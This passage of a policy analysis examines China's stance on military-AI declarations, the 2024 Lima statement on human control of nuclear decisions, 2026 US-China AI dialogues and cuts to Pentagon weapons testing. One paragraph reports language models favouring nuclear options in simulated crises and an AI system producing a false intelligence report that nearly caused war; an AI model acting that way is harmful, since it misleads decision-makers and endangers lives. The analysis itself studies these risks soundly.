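Chinese and Western commentators describe this position in different tones. Guo (2025), in *White Paper on Arms Control in New Era Demonstrates Responsibility of China*, an article for Global Times, presents the white paper as evidence that China is a responsible major power. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes a government that is trying to shape new security norms, contesting American behaviour more forcefully and choosing where to be transparent. Both describe a country that wants to lead in arms control, and a government with that ambition has an obvious reason to dislike signing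 a text that its main rival wrote.

This objection to American rule-making explains China's refusal of the Declaration well. Measures H and I came from the Pentagon's principles, so endorsing them would have meant accepting a rival's rules. The objection explains the later refusals less well. Two American allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, lead the REAIM process, but China endorsed the text of the summit that the Netherlands hosted. In A Coruña, China did not sign even though the United States also stayed out.

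Paragraph 19 of the Blueprint may have contributed to China's refusal to endorse it. In that paragraph, reproduced in The Readable's *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024), the endorsing states acknowledge the Declaration by name, along with several UN processes, and write that all of these should complement one another. The Call to Action had no such reference. China may have been reluctant to give the Declaration that standing, though this would be a small reason to refuse a whole document.

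Another explanation, from analysts cited by Wang, is that China is more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. Yuan (2026) calls AI indispensable to the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and quotes Xi Jinping's 2022 call to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Just Security likewise expects China to be wary of moving quickly towards limits on its current military advantages, even though it publicly supports a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The five characteristics in the 2022 paper support this view, because a ban that narrow would barely constrain the PLA.

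But the Blueprint would also have constrained the PLA very little. The endorsing states promised only further discussion of testing, and they stressed that work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research and experimentation without hampering them. A government that cared only about its freedom of action could have signed this and carried on as before, so China must have expected some disadvantage from signing, perhaps that later texts would build on it.

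The Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons is a more likely obstacle. The endorsing states called it crucial to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Two months later, in the Lima statement, Xi affirmed human control only over the decision itself. Software that warns of incoming missiles informs the decision without making it, and a government might want to stay free to decide how it uses such software. China's failure to support resolution 80/23 also suggests that it is least willing to accept limits where nuclear weapons are involved. The United States didn't support that resolution either, but it endorsed the Blueprint, so one nuclear power evidently found the paragraph tolerable.

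Secrecy is a weaker explanation for China's refusals than it first appears, because none of the texts it declined would have forced it to open a test range or show its records to foreigners. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought that detailed transparency was never likely, but that judgment was about China's nuclear arsenal and strategic thinking.

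China also accepts foreign inspectors in other fields. By its own count in the white paper, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. It also supports a treaty protocol with verification for biological weapons. These examples show that China doesn't object to all outside checks, but not that it would allow inspectors into a laboratory that trains targeting models, which would reveal much more about the PLA than a chemical inspection at a civilian factory does. China's secrecy is probably a better guide to what it would withhold after endorsing a text on testing than to why it has not endorsed one.

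The chemical weapons treaty also differs from the Declaration in that all its parties answer to the same international inspectors. The Declaration has no such body, so if China endorsed it, American officials and analysts would be among the first to judge whether Chinese testing was "rigorous". China's complaint about sanctions suggests that it expects rivals to use such judgements against it. It has some grounds for this, since Kathleen Hicks contrasted the Declaration's supporters with America's competitors.

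China's wariness of being judged by others' standards probably explains more of its record than anything else. It fits China's endorsement of the Call to Action, which contains almost nothing to judge a state by, and its insistence in 2022 that countries choose their own measures. It also fits China's preference for the UN, because in a forum that works by consensus China can remove a standard it dislikes before anyone applies it. The experts' group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, and in September 2026 China let it adopt a report whose earlier draft covered testing.

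That report binds nobody, however, so China gave up little by not blocking it. China's response would reveal more if a UN working group drafted detailed guidance on testing military AI. If China accepted the guidance, its main objection to the earlier texts was presumably to who had written them. If it agreed to the meetings but removed the detail, a desire for military freedom would seem the better explanation for its objections.

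### What rivals can expect of each other

China has joined no text with a detailed provision on testing. Its treaty duty under Article 36 to review new weapons is legally stronger than anything in the Declaration, but the article does not specify how much testing a review needs. The Call to Action is the only summit text that both China and the United States have endorsed. By endorsing it, both acknowledged that adopting AI without enough testing can do harm, but neither promised the other any particular conduct.

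In the stag hunt described earlier, an American official would need to be at least two-thirds sure that China will test fully. The Chinese papers are some evidence that the PLA worries about unreliable weapons, though any army would. They offer the official little other reassurance, because China could cut its tests of a drone short in response to an American programme and still maintain that it was improving reliability and keeping people in control. Chinese planners have slightly more evidence about American intentions, since the United States has at least endorsed measure I. But it has since suspended its work on the Declaration and told its forces to move faster.

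Negotiators could still start from the shared principles. China has already written that countries should avoid premature use, so American diplomats could ask when using a targeting model would be premature. One answer might be when nobody has tested it in the conditions where it would operate, or since its last major update. China would find it harder to dismiss a standard based on its own phrase as imposed by a foreign bloc. The workshops China proposed in 2022 would be a natural place to discuss such a standard.

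## What did Biden and Xi agree in 2024, and what has followed?

Presidents Biden and Xi made the first direct commitment between the United States and China on military AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The White House's official summary records it in two sentences. The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and stressed the need "to consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024), in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, reported both sentences for Reuters and noted that this was the two countries' first such declaration. The Chinese government's summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not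 AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The second sentence is the only part of the Lima statement that comes close to addressing testing, and it closely follows the wording of China's 2023 initiative on AI governance. An American diplomat could argue that fielding an untested weapon is imprudent, and a Chinese diplomat would find it awkward to disagree. But the leaders did not say what conduct would count as prudent, so neither side could easily show that the other had fallen short.

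Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters the same day that "you need to start somewhere" and that human control was a good basic principle to build from, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried that in the longer term two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He also distinguished nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. The Lima statement was a step towards risk reduction. Asked by a reporter, Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would honour the agreement.

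### How the two governments reached it

The idea came from a 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. American officials put nearly the same commitment into the February 2023 version of the Declaration, then dropped it during the negotiations that followed.

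They kept pressing the other nuclear powers separately. Euronews' *أمريكا تحذر من إشراف الذكاء الاصطناعي على الأسلحة النووية* (2024) reported that on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match the three countries' pledge. He called it a very important norm of responsible behaviour for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. China had other priorities, and in February had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty among themselves against using nuclear weapons first.

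Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. China's Foreign Ministry led one delegation, and the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the other, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. Asia Financial reports that these talks probably did not touch on nuclear decisions, so negotiators may well have settled the Lima wording elsewhere. Sullivan did not explain how they reached it. When a reporter pointed out that China had declined the Blueprint for Action in Seoul two months earlier, Sullivan replied that he could not speak for China's decision-making.

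China could accept the Lima statement without changing its position on the Blueprint, which also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision. In Lima, Xi was negotiating as an equal with one other president. The statement's narrower scope probably made agreement possible, but it leaves out most of the places where AI is likely to affect a nuclear decision.

### A false warning

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The scenario below is invented, and nobody in it breaks the Lima statement.

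A state uses heat-detecting satellites to watch for missile launches. A recognition model examines the images, and a second program compares its alerts with intelligence reports. A decision-support system then gives the head of state a summary and a list of options. Only the head of state can order a launch.

The developers want no more than one false alarm per 100,000 hours in which no attack occurs. By the rule of three, they need about 300,000 hours without a false alarm to support that rate. Live monitoring would take 34 years, so they plan to replay old recordings and simulate new ones. After 3,000 hours without a false alarm, a rival unveils a faster warning system, and the government immediately puts its own into service. Officers continue to quote the design figure of 1 in 100,000 in their briefings.

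Some months later, during a crisis, sunlight reflects off high cloud at an angle the tests didn't cover, and the model classifies the flashes as missiles. The second program finds reports of troop movements consistent with an attack. The head of state has perhaps ten minutes to decide.

How much should the head of state believe the alert? Let $r$ be the chance, before any alert, that an attack begins in a given hour. Let $t$ be the share of real attacks that the model catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

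$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,f}$$

Suppose the crisis is bad enough to put $r$ at 1 in 10,000, and the model catches 99 per cent of attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Clean hours needed to support it | Chance that the alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 91% |

Officers relying on the design figure tell the head of state that an attack is 91 per cent likely. But the tests showed only that the false-alarm rate was probably below 1 in 1,000, so the true chance of an attack could be as low as 9 per cent. If the head of state launches, a human has controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons throughout, and the state has kept its promise. The harm came from skipping 297,000 hours of testing because of a rival, which is corner-cutting as defined earlier.

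Even the 9 per cent relies on assumptions that favour the testers. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so the 99 per cent is a guess based on simulations. The clean hours came mostly from peacetime, and a crisis brings more aircraft, exercises and jamming that can cause the model to make mistakes. The troop movements are weaker confirmation than they seem, because armies also move in crises that do not end in an attack.

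One could object that human control exists to catch this kind of error, and a famous case supports the objection. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight reflecting off clouds as five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to start with more than five missiles and partly because he did not trust the new system.

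Petrov's judgement is a good argument for keeping people in charge, but he could see for himself that the alert was odd, and he knew that the system was unproven. A head of state who receives a fluent summary, with the alert already matched to other intelligence, has fewer clues that something is wrong, and fewer still if the system's reliability figure is inflated. People can use their control well only if they know how far to trust the software, and they can learn that only from testing.

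AI may also influence the options on the list. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, cites research in which some large language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also describes an episode in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, when an AI system produced a false intelligence report that, by the magazine's account, almost led to war between Washington and Beijing. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close the two countries came. A war would still have required a person to act on the report, so keeping people in charge of the decision would not have removed the danger.

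The wording of the 2022 pledge would have helped a little more. Classifying the flashes is plainly critical to informing the decision, so the pledge would have required a person to be involved before the alert reached the head of state. That person might have recognized the flashes as sunlight. But the pledge does not require testing either, and an analyst with the same inflated reliability figure might have passed the alert on.

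### What is the Lima statement worth?

Critics can reasonably say that Xi and Biden promised something they would have done anyway. Few leaders want to give up the power to decide on nuclear war, especially to software. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but have still not formally committed to renouncing such uses. In the earlier game, the harm $d$ from giving up control is so large that each state does better by keeping it, whatever its rival does. A promise in that situation is little evidence of how either state would behave when caution requires a sacrifice.

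Still, the statement rules out fully automatic nuclear retaliation, which a frightened government might want. A state that expects a first strike to kill its leaders has a reason to build a system that retaliates without them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one called Perimeter, which could pass on a launch order after an attack had destroyed the leadership, although officers still had to carry it out. As warning times shrink, governments may be more tempted to remove those officers. It is useful to have both presidents on record against doing so before either country has a fully automatic system to justify.

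The statement was also a diplomatic achievement. Asia Financial reports that Washington had spent months trying to overcome China's resistance to nuclear talks, and that an earlier round had stalled. An agreement that is very easy to keep is a sensible first step with a government that has refused most others, and it gives later negotiators wording that both sides have already accepted.

It is less certain that they can get from there to testing, but Perry World House gives two reasons for thinking that further agreements on AI and nuclear weapons are possible. One is that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would not be out of date within months. The other is that much military AI has commercial origins, and companies have already published some of the standards and testing practices that govern it. Negotiators could refer to these without either side revealing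 a secret programme. This would work better for a general-purpose language model than for software that reads the heat signatures of missiles, which has few civilian equivalents.

An obvious next step would be to extend the Lima statement to cover the information behind a decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as the decision itself. For example, each state could commit to having an independent team test any AI in its warning system, and to telling the people who rely on an alert how often such alerts have been wrong. Neither state would have to show the other its results, and each benefits if the other's warnings are accurate.

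The nuclear-armed states have been reluctant to go further at the UN. All of them voted against resolution 80/23 or abstained, even Britain and France, which had made the broader pledge in 2022. They may have objected to other states using the General Assembly to set rules for their arsenals, so the votes are not evidence that any of them wants a machine to decide on nuclear war.

The Global Commission on REAIM recommended a binding agreement, which would survive a change of president better than the two sentences in the Lima readout. But if it covered no more than those sentences do, a state could comply fully and still have the false warning described above.

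### The talks of 2026

By May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting, the two governments had held no further official talks on AI, according to World Journal. President Trump then visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before Xi's return visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed there that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI, War on the Rocks reports.

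The two governments described the September summit differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry listed both but kept calling the technology AI, according to *王毅：中美有能力发展和管控人工智能* (2026) in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. The Chinese government also affirmed, in its readout quoted by War on the Rocks, that "AI must be kept under human control". This sentence is much broader than the Lima statement because it applies to all AI, but it is also vaguer because it does not mention nuclear weapons or any particular decision.

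The Trump administration now says "SI" instead of "AI". Trump told reporters that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The change matters because the states that endorsed the Pathways to Action used "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human abilities. If a targeting drone's recognition model malfunctioned, an American official might count it as an SI incident, while someone using the older meaning would not. The two governments will need to agree on which failures they have promised to report.

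Officials could use a channel of this kind to quickly explain a malfunction that looked like the start of an attack. In September the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reports. But the AI measures included no means of verification or enforcement, and War on the Rocks classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

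A reliable channel would not replace testing, and in the earlier game it could weaken the reason to test. It would reduce the escalation risk $s$, which makes a given malfunction less dangerous but also makes cutting corners less risky. When $s = 2$, a state with $d = 1.5$ gets $-0.5$ by cutting corners against a careful rival, so it prefers to test. If the channel reduced $s$ to 1, it would gain 0.5 by cutting corners. This effect is probably small in practice, and it would be a bad reason to do without a channel.

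Testing became part of the talks in November. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported the same aim.

Bessent did not mention military systems in that remark. Companies "release" commercial models, whereas armed forces would more naturally speak of fielding a weapon. The plan therefore seems to cover the large general-purpose models that companies sell, at least for now. Some of what officials learn could also apply to military systems, because armed forces adapt commercial models for planning and intelligence work. A method for detecting when a model invents facts would help anyone relying on an intelligence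 summary. It would be much less useful for testing how a recognition model performs in snow or against an enemy trying to deceive it.

China may also be interested in standards. Lianhe Zaobao reports that in early October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster suggested the November dialogue could focus on standards for classifying and grading risks. This fits China's 2021 call to regulate military AI by tiers and categories. Grading risks is a reasonable first step towards agreeing on tests.

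Trump's remarks suggest that any exchange will be narrow. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News, and he put the American lead over China at a year or more. A government can explain how it tests its systems without revealing how capable they are, but officials who fear giving away a lead may not trust themselves to do so.

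### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

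If Xi agreed to this, it goes well beyond Lima, because it covers conventional as well as nuclear war. But VOA reports that none of the written statements issued after the talks mention the understanding. In China's more general account, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That account comes from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on the state news agency Xinhua and did not mention an agreement on military decisions. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) gave much the same version.

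The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version privately and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into something more specific. Trump was vaguer than his Treasury secretary. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi both thought some minimal limits would be good but had not discussed how to define them. Until China confirms the understanding, it is better evidence of what American officials would like to agree than of what China will do.

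Bessent's sentences also differ in scope. If a human must be involved in any military decision, the rule would apply to a single drone strike and even to the warship guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which neither navy is likely to switch off. If the rule covers only major operations, it would not apply to most individual strikes. The governments would have to decide what counts as major and how much human involvement is enough. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

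On either reading, the understanding shares the main weakness of the Lima statement. An officer who approves every target the model marks within two seconds is still involved in each strike, no matter how often the model mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. Liao told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He expects such mistakes to keep killing people until a catastrophic one forces a change. Clearer limits would help, as would field trials that measured whether officers ever overruled the software when it was wrong.

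Trump also told the economic summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). A private understanding between two presidents fits that position better than a UN text would, but it leaves each of them free to decide what it means and gives their officials little to carry out. The incident channel was also unfinished on the day of the meeting, when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides were due to settle its details in the coming days.

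Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and the three leaders issued a declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The full text, which Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) published in Greek, does not mention AI. If the dialogue happens, it would be a natural place to raise the testing of AI in early-warning systems, and it would include Russia.

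## Have the commitments changed how militaries test?

Armed forces have had more than three years to act on the earliest of these commitments, which date from February 2023. Evidence that a commitment changed how a military tests might include a new rule, funding for test ranges, a staffed office, or a delay in fielding a weapon. The change would have to come after the government endorsed the commitment, and be one the government would not have made otherwise. Outsiders can rarely prove that a government would not have acted anyway, but they can check the dates and whether officials cited the commitment as their reason.

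Governments often promise to do what they already do, in which case the promise did not cause the policy. It could still stop a later government from dropping the policy. The United States is the best place to look for this effect because it wrote the Declaration largely from its own rules, publishes more about its testing than most countries do, and has since changed governments.

### American policy before and after the Declaration

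Most of the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which it called "Responsible AI", is older than the Declaration. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, recounts the history in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026. In May 2021, a year after the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles, the deputy secretary of defense set out six tenets in a memorandum. They stress oversight, verification and "real-time monitoring", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In 2022 the Pentagon turned the tenets into a plan known as the Pathway, with 64 lines of effort assigned to its offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who runs the Pentagon's central AI office, writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry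 it out.

The Pentagon also revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, a few weeks before the State Department issued the first version of the Declaration. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). On testing, the Declaration mostly described what the Pentagon already required. One of the 2021 tenets was to work with allies "to advance global norms grounded in shared values", so the Pentagon's policy probably led to the Declaration's commitments on testing.

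After the revised Declaration came out in November 2023, the Pentagon published a new AI adoption strategy that same month. In March 2024 it issued guidance on reviewing the strategy every year, but GAO records that guidance as a response to one of GAO's own recommendations. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the CDAO's plan for carrying out the strategy and its AI policy were both overdue, and that the delay had left people unsure who was responsible for what.

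The manual behind the drone example dates from 2024, so the Declaration could have influenced it. But American policy had included verification and monitoring since 2021, and a department with hundreds of AI projects needed a manual anyway. The Declaration's clearest result was its working group on assurance, which appears to have published nothing.

### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, amid concerns that the armed services were not testing their weapons adequately. Its staff oversee the services' tests. They assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specification, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. The office also wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI.

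Hegseth reorganised the Pentagon's operational testing office in a memorandum of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He told the office to stop doing anything the law did not require and limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It had employed 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also put its senior civilian leaders on leave and gave officials seven days to end its contractor support. He justified this by saying that a review had found redundant work that hindered rapid fielding, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

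The office has since regained some of its posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the civilian positions it was allowed to fill, which need not match the number of people it employed:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
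| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO notes that several factors contributed. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. GAO did find that the changes had streamlined some processes.

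Former defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but feared losing an independent check, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the decision "will cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). That is a forecast, and GAO's evidence so far covers the office's capacity, not accidents.

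The cuts did not cancel any particular test of an AI system, and the services still run their own tests. They also did not clearly breach the Declaration. Measure I does not require an independent tester, so a government can cut its independent testers by half and still claim to test rigorously.

### "Speed wins"

In August 2025 the Pentagon had its chief digital and artificial intelligence officer (CDAO) start reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. According to MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI*, the change was part of an "AI-first" effort to unify and accelerate its work.

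Hegseth then issued his AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), on 9 January 2026. He called slowness a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" and wanted to "eliminate blockers" to a list of things that included test and evaluation. He seems to count testing rules among the obstacles, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though the wording could also mean that he wanted to remove whatever holds testing up.

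The strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Declaration is a political commitment, so it does not legally prevent the board from waiving a test requirement.

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models deployed within 30 days of their public release. In the earlier example, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 across twelve combinations of conditions took about 36,000 runs without a failure. A computer can put that many questions to a language model in 30 days, at 1,200 a day. But 30 days is very little time for field trials to test whether officers notice when the model is wrong.

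The strategy also redefines "Responsible AI", under a heading that replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses, and he orders officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. This passage does not mention safety, testing or monitoring, which were central to the older meaning. He also directs the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

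None of this abolishes testing. Hegseth asked for criteria for "robust experimentation" and for better simulation, which testers could use. But the metrics he listed measure speed, usage and effect on the mission. None is an error rate, though a model that failed often should do badly on mission effect. Annett writes in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* (National Defense University) that an emphasis on faster and better decisions tends to push multinational norms into the background.

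There is no sign that the Declaration slowed any of these changes. The United States had not publicly withdrawn its endorsement, yet Hegseth did not mention the Declaration in either memorandum. If he had felt bound by a promise to test rigorously, he would probably have addressed it before listing testing among the things to speed up.

### What Congress's auditors found

GAO's October 2026 review shows that the older policy had been only partly carried out. By April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during the reorganisation. A council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss Responsible AI did not meet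 from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the break.

GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI, including automatic target recognition. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, and six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. But four said that their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

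Those three answers are some of the best public evidence on whether the United States is keeping its promise under measure I, which covers a system's whole life. They are still weak evidence, because ten cases cannot represent 378 and some of the projects were so early that officials might reasonably not have planned the monitoring yet.

The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, and the inspector general had found the CDAO behind schedule even earlier. The change of administration therefore explains only part of the shortfall, because the government that wrote the Declaration was already struggling to carry out the policy behind it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, gave another reason when she said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", according to KJZZ. The Pentagon had made itself the same kind of promise it later made to other countries. Staff understood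 that the tenets were important, but they did not have the force of an instruction.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a formal charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reported, but had done neither by 22 October. A month earlier, three senators wrote that the agencies seemed to be putting faster adoption ahead of "effective governance".

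### Is it safer to field early and keep testing?

The Pentagon has a serious argument for moving faster. Under the January strategy, the armed forces are to give operators AI, gather their feedback within days and issue updates faster than an enemy can adapt. A laboratory cannot reproduce a war, and if approval takes years, developers will have replaced the software by the time it is approved. Fielding AI early reveals problems that no test library contains, and it means troops don't have to use something worse while they wait.

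A Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 connects operational evaluation to the automated systems through which developers release updates, and it calls for testing to be planned early, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). These rules would stop some careless updates, so the Pentagon has tightened some standards while loosening others.

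In November Hegseth applied similar thinking to weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes his memorandum as an attempt to reform a historically slow approval process. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and use earlier test data. They can grant temporary or conditional approval if tests show a low or manageable risk, according to the Pentagon's announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Temporary approval is reasonable for a base that comes under attack every night, because the base can defend itself while testing continues.

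The same memorandum makes requests harder to refuse. An official who refuses one has to document the reasons and send them to a task force, and one who has not decided within 30 days can expect the applicant to notify Hegseth's office. Lawyers will generally have ten days for a legal review once they have the information they need. That may be enough for a familiar gun with a new mount, but it is short for a system that uses machine learning to tell a drone from a light aircraft, especially if the lawyers want more test results.

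Continuous testing also produces less evidence than it may seem to. Suppose an army flies the drone from the earlier example 50 times a day and counts each flight as one independent run. After 30 days without a failure it has 1,500 runs, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 500. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 60 days without a failure. If a new model arrives every 30 days, the army can't reach 60 days of evidence unless it can show that the old results still apply to the new model. And if the true rate is 1 in 500, the army should expect about three failures a month, which could endanger people on the ground.

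A military may not notice the errors its model makes in the field. Testers know which vehicles are in their images, but nobody keeps a complete list of what was on a battlefield. An officer who approves every box the model draws around a suspected vehicle will not report the wrong ones.

Someone has to collect and study the test results. The Pentagon told GAO that its policies did not require it to collect lessons from its AI purchases, so it may miss chances to reuse good contract terms on testing. It had also cut the staff of its test office and left most of its Responsible AI posts empty. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do. GAO similarly says that troops will adopt AI faster if they have reason to trust it.

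For software that changes every month, testing throughout its life makes more sense than a single slow approval, and it is closer to the testing described in measure I. The critics' best reply is that the Pentagon has sped up approval while cutting the people who would do the ongoing testing.

### The unfinished directive

Directive 3000.09 could become the next clear case of loosening. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. He gave officials 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that his memorandum also calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and for an annual review of the directive.

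The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is presumably still in force. In June, Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against any revision that would compress testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force. According to *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026), he also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations. The drone in the example falls into this gap in the policy, since an officer decides on each strike.

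Rewriting the policy would not necessarily loosen it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. A clearer definition would help programme managers know when the stricter tests apply.

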